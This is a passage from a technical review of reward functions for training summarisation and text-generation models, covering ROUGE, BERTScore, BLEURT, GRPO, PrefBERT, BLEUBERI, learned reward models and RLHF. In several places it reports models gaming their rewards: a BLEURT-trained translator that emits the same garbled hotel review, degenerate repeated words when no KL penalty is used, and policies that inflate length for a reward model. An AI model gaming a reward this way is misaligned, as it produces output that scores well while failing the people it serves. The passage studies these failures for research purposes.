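|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.77 | 29.46 | – | – |
| ROUGE | 60.11 | 33.89 | – | – |
| ROUGE and supervised | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.8% | 21.3% |
| BERTScore and supervised | 66.64 | 31.28 | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| BERTScore | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.0% | 41.4% |

Training on each metric raised that metric most. Training on BERTScore alone also raised ROUGE-L above the supervised model's level, but training on ROUGE alone lowered BERTScore.

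Crowd workers then compared summaries of 500 randomly chosen test items without seeing the references. They preferred the summaries from the policy trained with BERTScore alone to those from the policy trained with ROUGE and the supervised loss, even though the BERTScore policy had the lower ROUGE-L. They judged its summaries more relevant in 48.7% of comparisons and less relevant in 38.5%, and more fluent in 54.0% and less fluent in 31.7%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

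However, the baseline in this comparison was unusually repetitive. Two thirds of its five-word sequences were repeats. Paulus and colleagues' system avoids repetition when it writes a summary, but Li and colleagues switched this step off to see how much repetition each reward produced by itself. Many workers may simply have preferred the less repetitive summary, and a simple rule against repetition could have provided much of that advantage without changing the reward.

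The second dataset, Gigaword, gives cleaner evidence. It pairs short news texts with headlines, where repetition is less of a problem. The policy trained on BERTScore and the supervised loss repeated more words than the ROUGE baseline, 20.2% against 11.6%. Workers still found its headlines more fluent in 40.2% of comparisons and less fluent in 19.6%. Its lead on relevance was smaller, 31.0% to 25.2%. Less repetition can't explain these results, so the BERTScore reward probably improved the wording.

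Li and colleagues also claim that their reward produces readable text without a supervised loss and so avoids exposure bias. This is true only of the second stage of training, because every policy had first learned to write by training on reference summaries with cross-entropy. The more limited claim is still interesting, since Paulus and colleagues' policy had also started from a supervised model and became barely readable once ROUGE was its only reward. However, readers did not rate Li and colleagues' own ROUGE-only version. The supervised loss may still have helped a little, since on CNN/DailyMail the version that kept it beat the ROUGE baseline by wider margins than the version without it, 51.1% to 34.1% on relevance and 55.8% to 28.5% on fluency.

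Individual headlines show what the BERTScore reward encourages. For a story about a fall on the Bombay stock exchange, the ROUGE-trained policy wrote "sensitive index down", and the BERTScore policies changed "down" to "drops". Neither word matches "falls" in the reference, so ROUGE stayed at 45.6, while BERTScore rose from 70.0 to 73.9. The change also made the headline grammatical. But in a cycling story, "takes victory" became "wins victory", which is unidiomatic. That lowered ROUGE by almost 12 points but BERTScore by only 0.15, because the vectors of "takes" and "wins" are close, so exact matching was more useful in this case.

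The workers judged relevance and fluency but not accuracy. The policy trained on BERTScore alone wrote nearly twice as many new five-word sequences as the baseline, and nobody checked how many were true.

### A metric trained on ratings, and the same hotel review for everything

BERTScore uses BERT's vectors without further training. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains BERT to predict human ratings. The model takes a reference sentence and a candidate together as input, and a final layer converts the result into a score. Training reduces the squared difference between this score and the human rating.

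Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained their network on 6.5 million artificial pairs, which they made by altering 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They replaced words, deleted words, or translated a passage into another language and back. For each pair, the network learned to predict automatic signals, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and whether one sentence implied the other. It then learned from several thousand human ratings of translations. On a 2017 translation benchmark, its Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.625, compared with 0.580 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.324 for BLEU.

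However, BLEURT could fail completely as a training reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on one metric at a time, using a method similar to Parnell and colleagues' RISK with 12 candidate translations per sentence. Training an English-to-German system on a later version of BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but reduced its BLEU score to zero. The system had learned to translate many different sentences as the same garbled German hotel review praising the location and staff. Two almost identical versions of this review made up more than a third of the 3,003 test translations.

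BLEURT scores this review 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you." and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the policy to produce. They suspect that BLEURT scores them highly because it was trained on similar data.

The failure depended on the target language. When the systems translated into English, training on BLEURT also raised several other metrics. Training on BERTScore caused no collapse in either direction, but from English to German BERTScore rose by only 0.7%. The policy had hardly changed, so this result is weak evidence about what harder training would do.

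Gehrmann writes that semantic metrics greatly reduced reward hacking, because a policy could no longer get a high score with relevant words in a meaningless order. Li and colleagues' summaries fit that account. BLEURT agrees with people better than BERTScore does on ordinary translations, yet it gave high scores to hotel reviews offered as translations of unrelated text. Raters had not been asked to judge such output, so their ratings could not reveal the fault. Yan and colleagues made their systems more robust by adding the supervised loss or combining BLEURT with other metrics, much as summarisation researchers had done with ROUGE.

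### GRPO

Much of the work from 2025 that trains language models on such scores uses GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each input $x$ the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, and each output's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the reference is again "police arrested two men", ROUGE-L is the reward, and the policy writes these four outputs:

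| Output | ROUGE-L | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "police arrested two men today" | 0.89 | +0.77 |
| "police arrested two" | 0.86 | +0.66 |
| "police arrested three men" | 0.75 | +0.27 |
| "officers detained a pair of men" | 0.20 | −1.70 |

The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.28. GRPO does not correct a reward that ranks outputs badly, so training makes the first three outputs, including the false one, more probable and the true paraphrase less probable.

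Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the updates independent of the reward's scale. If the differences between the four scores were all ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same. This suits BERTScore, whose values lie in a narrow band, but when all the outputs are about equally good, trivial differences between their scores count as much as large ones would.

The policy then maximises

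$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) \right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability when it was generated. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, making a good output more than 1.2 times as probable as it was then does not increase the objective further. GRPO takes this clipping from PPO. The last term is the KL penalty, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) found that their training was stable with $\beta$ at 0.02 and diverged without the penalty.

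### PrefBERT: a small scorer for long answers

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the 2019 one, followed BLEURT's approach to build a reward for GRPO. Their 150-million-parameter scorer, PrefBERT, compares a generated answer with a reference answer and predicts a human-style quality rating from 1 to 5, which they rescale to 0–1. They trained it on about 19,000 rated answers.

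The task was to answer open questions and follow written instructions, so this is not mainly a study of summarisation. The policies were small versions of Qwen 2.5, an open language model that had already learned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues trained them with four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and a reward model with three billion parameters that scores an answer without any reference. GPT-4 rated the results, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. For the three-billion-parameter policy:

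| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| Reference-free reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |

Training with the reference-free reward model mostly made the policy's answers longer, and they reached the maximum length by step 60. GPT-4 rated these answers favourably, but the human raters did not.

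PrefBERT did best with human raters, but it is unclear by how much. Its mean rating is only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's, and in an analysis of the raters' rankings the two policies have almost the same share of wins among seven models, 17.4% and 17.1%. PrefBERT's reported ratings also contain an error, because its ratings of 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three sets of questions can't average to the overall 3.36. If the three ratings are right, PrefBERT's lead is larger than 0.05.

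Some of the improvement was in layout. The policy trained with PrefBERT used headings, lists or similar formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 22% for the policy trained on ROUGE-L, and raters often found such answers easier to read. The PrefBERT policy's answers were not necessarily more accurate. One that the researchers present as an improvement describes Jagadeesh Kanna as a technology entrepreneur, while the reference answer says he is a film actor.

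Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore may have given too weak a signal, since both rewards rose little during training. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so small differences alone would not weaken the updates. More likely, the differences had little to do with answer quality.

### BLEUBERI: plain BLEU with better references

A month before PrefBERT, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly the opposite result. It used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers. The prompts had no reference answers, so strong language models wrote them. With one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the answer with the higher BLEU was the user's choice more than 72% of the time. With five references by different models, agreement rose to 74.2%. Two reward models of 8 and 27 billion parameters reached 76.7% and 77.6%,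 and choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%.

BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on the source of the references. When a model with only half a billion parameters wrote them, BLEU agreed with users 60.9% of the time, less often than length did. When Claude wrote them, ROUGE-L and BERTScore performed about as well as BLEU.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They chose the 5,000 of 50,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU, and took one reference for each from the Tulu 3 dataset. About 45% of the references for the full 50,000 came from people and the rest from language models. Training with BLEU raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average on four instruction-following benchmarks, all scored by a model judge, from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 45.9, and training with random rewards raised it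 to 35.3.

Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing their origin. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good as the other answer in 67.5% of pairs, and the second researcher did so in 52.5%. Because these figures count ties in favour of the BLEU-trained policy, they support only the claim that the two sets of answers were roughly equal in quality.

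After the same number of steps, ordinary supervised training on the same references reached 45.8 on Qwen 7B, slightly above the BLEU reward. On the three-billion-parameter model, it led by 37.7 to 33.8. Much of the improvement appears to come from good references, whichever method uses them.

### Word matching or weak references?

Chang and colleagues' smaller experiments on the 1,000 hardest prompts come closest to separating the score from the reference. All of them start from Qwen 2.5 7B:

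| Reward | References | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 34.3 |
| BLEU | One, from Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| BLEU | Five, from Tulu 3 and four models | 44.2 |
| BERTScore | Five | 44.2 |
| BLEU | One, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU | One, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Replacing BLEU with BERTScore did not change the average score, but changing the source of the references moved it by more than ten points. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512. Gemini is a strong model, so poor answers alone don't explain the problem with its references. A useful reference has to be something the policy could plausibly produce. One reference can be enough, since a single one from Tulu 3 did slightly better than five.

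Poor references may also explain why ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards improved the model so little in the PrefBERT study. About a third of the training questions came from a Reddit forum, and Li and colleagues describe many of the answers there as casual, low in quality or wrong. They also started from a model that could already follow instructions, which left less room for improvement.

Better references don't make the choice of score irrelevant, however. Elmakies and colleagues, at IBM, trained a speech model to answer questions about audiobook recordings, with reference answers written by a language model. They used GRPO and changed only the reward:

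| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 40.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.9 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 38.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| METEOR reward | 37.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

Training on each reward gave the best result on that reward's own score but usually lowered others. Training on ROUGE-L instead of BLEU raised ROUGE-L by 0.5 points but lowered BLEU by 7 and METEOR by 9. The researchers recommend BLEU as the reward because it gave the best average across all the scores. No people rated the answers, so this shows only that BLEU is the best compromise among measures of similarity to the reference.

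For summarisation, the evidence points to both causes. The 2019 experiments kept the CNN/DailyMail highlights and changed only the score, and readers noticed an improvement. But some of the highlights omit a key point, and a policy can't learn that point from them. A summary that included it would tend to lose precision under BERTScore, as it would under ROUGE.

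## Reward functions learned from human ratings

Researchers can also collect human ratings of a limited number of summaries, fit a scoring function to them, and use that function to compute the much larger number of rewards that training needs. The function takes only the document and the summary as input, so the reward no longer depends on what one reference summary includes. Most of the early work came from one laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

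### A score that fits the ratings but fails under search

Peyrard and Gurevych (2018), in *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization*, used human ratings from two summarisation contests held in 2008 and 2009. More than 50 systems summarised sets of ten news articles, using at most 100 words per set. Assessors gave every summary a Pyramid score for its content and a responsiveness score for its overall quality.

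Peyrard and Gurevych fitted a linear regression to predict each kind of mark from features of the summary, such as how often its word sequences occur in the articles and how much it repeats itself. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of extracts, to search for the extract with the highest predicted mark.

The difficulty was that the rated summaries were all of a few similar kinds. A regression may wrongly predict a high mark for a summary unlike any that the assessors saw, and a search for high marks will find it. Peyrard and Gurevych therefore generated 100 extra summaries per topic for each feature, covering the range from its lowest to its highest value. They scored these with ROUGE-2, fitted another regression to the scores, and added all three predictions together, with double weight on Pyramid. Two annotators marked the resulting extracts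 on ten topics from each contest:

| What the search maximised | Human mark, 2008 | Human mark, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Pyramid score | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Predicted responsiveness | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Predicted ROUGE-2 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| All three combined | 4.09 | 4.03 |
| Best earlier method | 4.03 | 3.91 |

The Pyramid regression predicted assessors' marks better than any existing scoring function that Peyrard and Gurevych tried. Yet on the 2008 topics, the extracts it scored highest did worse than those of LexRank (3.74), a simple method that uses no training data. The differences are small and come from only two annotators and twenty topics, but Peyrard and Gurevych also report that the functions fitted to human judgements "behave badly under optimization" when used alone. Adding ROUGE helped, probably because it supplied scores for bad summaries that no person had rated.

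### Learning from one reader's choices

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, designed a system that adapts to a single reader and a single set of articles. An earlier method updated its policy once after each answer from the reader and then discarded the answer, so it needed hundreds of thousands of answers. APRIL keeps them and works in two stages:

1. It shows the reader pairs of summaries, asks which is better, and fits a ranking function to the answers. Because ten answers are very little data, it mixes in Ryang and Abekawa's hand-made score.
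2. It trains a policy on that ranking function. The reward of a summary is the share of other summaries that it beats.

The ranking function can score any number of summaries, so ten answers are enough for thousands of rounds of training.

In these experiments, however, the "reader" was a program that preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score, sometimes with random mistakes. Seven people judged only the finished summaries, on three topics, and all seven preferred APRIL's to the earlier method's.

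Real readers came in with an extended version of the work. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, had twelve people compare pairs of summaries. A comparison took 43 seconds on average, while marking the important word pairs in one summary took 102. How often people chose the summary with the higher ROUGE depended on the size of the gap. With $U$ for a ROUGE-based quality score from 0 to 10, this curve fitted their choices well:

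$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)/2.14}}$$

Two summaries about the Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas had scores 1.03 points apart. The formula predicts that 62% of people will choose the higher-scoring one, and seven of the twelve did. For another pair, 5.06 points apart, it predicts 91%, and all twelve chose the higher-scoring summary. Gao and colleagues treat disagreement with ROUGE as noise in the answers, although some of it may come from errors in ROUGE. Either way, one person's choice is less informative when the two scores are closer.

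Seven people then answered ten questions on each of three topics. In 15 of 21 cases, they preferred the summary APRIL produced using their answers over one produced without them. On one topic, four of the seven preferred the summary based on their answers, even though such summaries had a lower average ROUGE score.

### A reward that imitates ROUGE

In the next forerunner, *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) learned a reward function from ROUGE instead of human ratings. They drew 3,000 random extracts for each training topic, ranked them by ROUGE, and fitted a linear function to the ranking. The function does not take reference summaries as input, so it can supply rewards for new articles that have none. A new policy then learns from these rewards for each new set of articles.

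The learned function's rank correlation with the ROUGE ranking was between 0.56 and 0.62 on three datasets, compared with 0.30 to 0.37 for the hand-made reward of Rioux and colleagues. When policies were trained on each reward with the same algorithm, the learned reward raised ROUGE-1 from 37.2 to 39.3 on the 2004 contest data. Nobody rated the summaries, so the experiment shows only that a learned function can substitute for ROUGE.

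Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Number all $N$ possible summaries of an input from worst to best, so that the best has rank $N$. Let $\sigma^*$ be the true rank and $\hat\sigma$ the learned one. Suppose that the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every summary, and that training brings the policy's average learned rank within $\delta$ of the top. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^*(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(y)] - \epsilon \;\ge\; N - \delta - \epsilon$$

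The guarantee weakens as $\epsilon$ grows. With 3,000 possible summaries and an $\epsilon$ of 1,000, the policy could settle on a summary a third of the way down the true ranking. A correlation of 0.6 over random extracts puts no useful limit on the largest error, and a search for high scores tends to end where the function overestimates most. The proof therefore assumes that the failure Peyrard and Gurevych had observed does not occur.

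### Two ways to learn from the same ratings

Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries of single news articles, using Chaganty and colleagues' human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The model, $R(x, y)$, takes an article $x$ and a summary $y$, and they tried two losses for training it.

The regression loss makes the reward match the average human rating $R^*$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean of } \big(R^*(x,y) - R(x,y)\big)^2$$

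The preference loss uses only the order of the ratings. It takes two summaries of the same article, with rewards $r^+$ for the one that people rated higher and $r^-$ for the other, and turns the rewards into a probability:

$$P = \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+} + e^{r^-}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}, \qquad L_{\text{pref}} = -\log P$$

If the rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and $P$ is 0.69. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result. Now suppose that raters gave summary A an average of 0.6 and summary B an average of 0.4, and compare two possible reward models:

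| Rewards for A and B | Regression loss | Probability that A is better | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.45 and 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The regression loss is far lower for the model in the bottom row, even though that model puts the two summaries in the wrong order. The preference loss is lower for the model that orders them correctly. Training on the preference loss widens the gap between the two rewards. The gradient with respect to that gap has size $1 - P$, which is 0.31 for the upper row and 0.51 for the lower one, so pairs that the model gets wrong produce a larger gradient.

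The preference loss ignores how much better one summary is than the other. A pair rated 0.6 and 0.4, which may differ by one rater's opinion, counts as much as a pair rated 1 and −1. The loss also excludes pairs with equal ratings. Five summaries per article give ten pairs, so the 500 articles give at most 5,000.

### A frozen encoder and a small network

Because they had so little data, Böhm and colleagues used BERT with its parameters unchanged instead of training a large model from scratch. They passed the article and the summary through BERT separately and took one vector from each. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer texts into overlapping windows. They then used the ratings to train a small network, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, to turn the two vectors into a reward.

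They also built a model that spells out what a good summary should be like. It compares each of the $N$ summary sentences $s_i$ with each of the $M$ article sentences $d_j$, and with the other summary sentences:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{NM} \sum_{i,j} \cos(s_i, d_j) \;-\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N(N-1)/2} \sum_{k<l} \cos(s_k, s_l)^2$$

The left-hand term rewards similarity to the article and the right-hand one penalises repetition, with $\alpha$ at 0.85. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set, gave these results. Precision has the same meaning as in the earlier test of ROUGE and is given for the preference loss:

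| Reward model | Spearman, regression loss | Spearman, preference loss | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyrard and Gurevych's features | 0.177 | 0.175 | 26.8% |
| Convolutional encoder and small network | 0.311 | 0.318 | 48.1% |
| Similarity and repetition, convolutional encoder | 0.340 | 0.396 | 49.9% |
| Similarity and repetition, BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 | 48.5% |
| BERT and small network | 0.487 | 0.505 | 55.6% |

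The choice of loss matters much less than combining BERT with a model that can learn which features to use. A weakness of the similarity formula is that it weights all article sentences equally when it averages over them. In a 20-sentence article, a summary sentence that repeats the key sentence exactly and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other 19 sentences scores 0.24, while a vague sentence with a similarity of 0.3 to every sentence scores 0.30.

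The best model does far better than ROUGE-1 (0.290 and 39.2%), but more than 40% of the summaries it marks as good are not. If each model picks two summaries per article, the published precision and recall imply that about 37% of all the summaries are good, so picking at random would give about the same precision.

Two features of the data limit what can be concluded from this correlation. The reward model receives the article, but the raters had not seen it, so training on their ratings did little to teach the model to check whether a summary is true or covers the main point. The test summaries also came from the same four systems and the same human-written highlights as the training summaries. Some of the correlation may therefore come from recognising output typical of a weak system, which would not help to choose between two outputs of one policy.

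### NeuralTD: a new policy for every article

Böhm and colleagues used their best reward model to train two systems. NeuralTD, which comes from Gao and colleagues' 2019 extension of APRIL, is an improved version of Ryang and Abekawa's program and, like it, learns afresh for each input. A neural network $V$ predicts the final reward that an unfinished draft will lead to, and the probability of adding sentence $s$ to draft $d$ is

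$$\pi(s) = \frac{e^{V(d,\,s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{V(d,\,s')}}$$

If three possible additions have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5, the program chooses them with probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

The program trains $V$ on a complete summary and its earlier drafts. The target for the complete summary is its actual reward, and the target for each earlier draft is the prediction for the draft one sentence longer. An older copy of the network makes these predictions so that the targets do not shift at every step. The final reward thus comes to affect the predictions for all the drafts, back to the opening sentence. When Gao and colleagues trained NeuralTD and the older linear version with the same ROUGE-based reward, NeuralTD reached a higher ROUGE-1 on all three of their datasets, with 49.2 against 47.3 on one of them.

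For news, Böhm and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to the learned reward for each of the article's first three sentences that the extract includes. The five people who rated REFRESH and Chen and Bansal's extractor on 30 articles, with marks out of 3, also rated NeuralTD:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Tokens | Human rating | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD, learned reward and bonus | 39.6 | 85.6 | 2.52 | 70% |
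| REFRESH | 40.0 | 83.4 | 2.27 | 33% |
| Chen and Bansal's extractor | 41.5 | 94.5 | 1.66 | 7% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because of ties. The human ratings put the systems in the reverse order of ROUGE-1, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0088 for NeuralTD's lead over REFRESH.

The comparison with REFRESH is good evidence that people liked NeuralTD's extracts, but weak evidence that the learned reward is the reason. The two systems differ in algorithm as well as reward, because REFRESH trains one policy in advance for all articles, while NeuralTD trains separately on each article before summarising it. Böhm and colleagues did not test NeuralTD with ROUGE as its reward, which would have isolated the effect of the learned reward.

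The bonus is another possible explanation. An extract with all three opening sentences gains 1.5. The researchers chose the amount by reading summaries produced with bonuses from 0.1 to 0.9, so the reward partly reflects their own judgement. Lead-3 was not among the systems people rated, though SummEval's experts later rated it above most trained systems. Without lead-3, or a version of NeuralTD without the bonus, the comparison can't show how much the learned reward added beyond a simple preference for the opening sentences.

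### One system, two rewards

The abstractive experiment is a cleaner test. Böhm and colleagues used Chen and Bansal's full system, kept the rewriter fixed, and trained the extractor with either ROUGE or the learned reward.

The extractor still earns a reward after every sentence, which is now the difference that the new sentence makes to the learned score. For a summary of two sentences, these differences add up to

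$$\big[R(s_1) - R(\varnothing)\big] + \big[R(s_1, s_2) - R(s_1)\big] = R(s_1, s_2) - R(\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty summary. The scores of unfinished drafts cancel out, which avoids the problem that Rioux and colleagues had with rewards after every insertion. The finished summary earns its learned reward once more at the end.

Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles, taking into account content, brevity, grammar and faithfulness to the article:

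| Reward for the extractor | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Rated higher | Summaries with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 3 of 20 | 6 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 15 of 20 | 2 |

The learned reward won on 15 articles, lost on three and tied on two. If neither version were better, a split this uneven among the 18 untied articles would occur less than 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of articles.

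The choice of raters is harder to rule out. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) note that standard significance tests treat every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many summaries and may consistently favour one system's style. They simulated studies in which no system was better than another, with 100 articles and three ratings per summary. Common tests showed a difference up to eight times as often as they should, and the problem was worse when few people did all the rating. Böhm and colleagues' p-value of 0.0057 may therefore overstate how likely other readers are to agree with their three raters.

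Some of the gain came from less repetition. Even if each repetitive summary lost a full point on the three-point scale, having four fewer of them would explain only 0.2 of the 0.45 difference. The rest would have to come from something else, such as a better choice of sentences.

The two versions also differ in when they stop. Böhm and colleagues made the version with the learned reward stop adding sentences once its summary had 1.2 times as many tokens as the reference. They chose this limit because the ROUGE version's summaries were about that long, which makes the comparison fairer. But a system in ordinary use has no reference to measure, and the experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward would have kept summaries short without the limit.

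The evidence supports only a modest claim. When a reward learned from ratings replaced ROUGE in the same system, three readers clearly preferred the new summaries, which were similar in length but scored 1.7 ROUGE points lower. Böhm and colleagues contrast their 2,500 ratings with the 287,000 reference summaries that supervised systems need. This contrast is fairly accurate for NeuralTD, although 500 of the rated summaries were themselves references. It is not accurate for the abstractive system, whose rewriter had already learned from the references.

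The reward also could not correct the rewriter's mistakes. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, turned up late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. At best, the extractor could learn to avoid sentences that the rewriter distorts, and ratings from people who had not seen the article are of little use for learning this.

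### A good reward and a good metric

Böhm and colleagues argue that an evaluation metric should rank summaries at every level of quality and work for different genres and for both extracts and abstracts, while a reward may serve a single task. They did not claim to have built a good metric.

Their own model fits this description. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) tested it on the contest summaries that Peyrard and Gurevych used, each covering ten articles. Its Spearman correlation with the Pyramid scores was −0.001 for one year and 0.043 for the other. ROUGE-1, with four references per topic, reached 0.632 and 0.692, and even the hand-made reward of Rioux and colleagues reached 0.247 and 0.354. Gao and colleagues attributed the model's low correlations to the change from one article to ten. Another likely reason is that Pyramid scores measure content, while the model learned from judgements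 made without the article.

Later theory supports the idea that some errors matter more in a reward than others. In training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so small differences near the top have large effects. Suppose three summaries with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2 start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

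| Reward model | Probability of the best summary | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 1.85 |
| Swaps the two worst | 87% | 1.75 |
| Swaps the two best | 12% | 1.10 |

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches the same conclusion more generally, finding that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs and that ranking the good outputs correctly is enough to guide training. Once a policy writes mostly good summaries, the reward has to identify the best of them, not just separate good from mediocre. A model that marks two in five summaries as good has not been shown to do this.

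Under the theory, a reward need not rank bad summaries correctly against one another, but it still has to score them low, including kinds that no one has rated. In that respect, the requirement is stricter for a reward than for a metric. One case in the theory is a reward that reverses the order of the worst outputs but still scores them all below a fixed limit. Peyrard and Gurevych's search, by contrast, found extracts that were poor summaries but had top scores.

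A reward needs to give summaries clearly different scores as well as rank them correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes. In the two-summary police example from the background section, rewards of 0.75 and 0.20 moved the policy's parameter by 0.1375 on average. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 would move it by only 0.005, even if they ranked the summaries correctly. A more accurate reward model can therefore be less effective for training, and the best one for one policy may not be the best for another. GRPO avoids part of this problem by rescaling the rewards within each group.

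A good reward can also be a good metric. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), reward models trained on human comparisons of summaries agreed with *SummEval*'s expert ratings better than any of the automatic scores that Fabbri and colleagues had tested. The narrowness of Böhm and colleagues' model probably comes from its 2,500 ratings and how people gave them, rather than from its use as a reward.

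## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Böhm and colleagues trained their reward model on 2,500 ratings, using a frozen copy of BERT. In the same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected up to 60,000 human choices between summaries for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used these choices to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, as both a reward model and a policy. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, improved the procedure. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is one of the main ways to fit language models to people's preferences.

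### From choices to a reward

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several summaries of each document from the current policy or from other models.
2. Ask a person to read the document and choose the best summary.
3. Train a reward model to predict these choices.
4. Train the policy with PPO to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a new output layer that returns a single number instead of word probabilities. It has already learned a lot about language in pre-training, so it mainly has to learn from the human choices which summaries people prefer.

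Ziegler and colleagues showed people four summaries at a time, which spreads the effort of reading the document over more candidates. If $y_b$ is the chosen summary, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

With two summaries instead of four, this loss becomes Böhm and colleagues' preference loss, which Stiennon and colleagues used. It depends only on differences between rewards, so Stiennon and colleagues could shift the scale to make the reference summaries average 0. On that scale, a summary with a reward of 1 has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred to a reference summary with a reward of 0.

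### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

Both teams subtracted a penalty from the learned reward $r$. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $p_\theta$ for the policy, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a summary has a learned reward of 1.5 and training has raised its log-probability from −40 to −26. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, so the full reward is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8.

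The average of this log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, measured in nats. Stiennon and colleagues' final policy with 1.3 billion parameters was 18 nats from its starting model, and the one with 6.7 billion was 14 nats from its own. In a 48-token summary, 14 nats means each token is on average about a third more probable than under the starting model.

The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from producing the same output every time. In a side experiment without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for positive-sounding story continuations, and it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

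The policy with the highest average full reward is the ideal policy from the previous section:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

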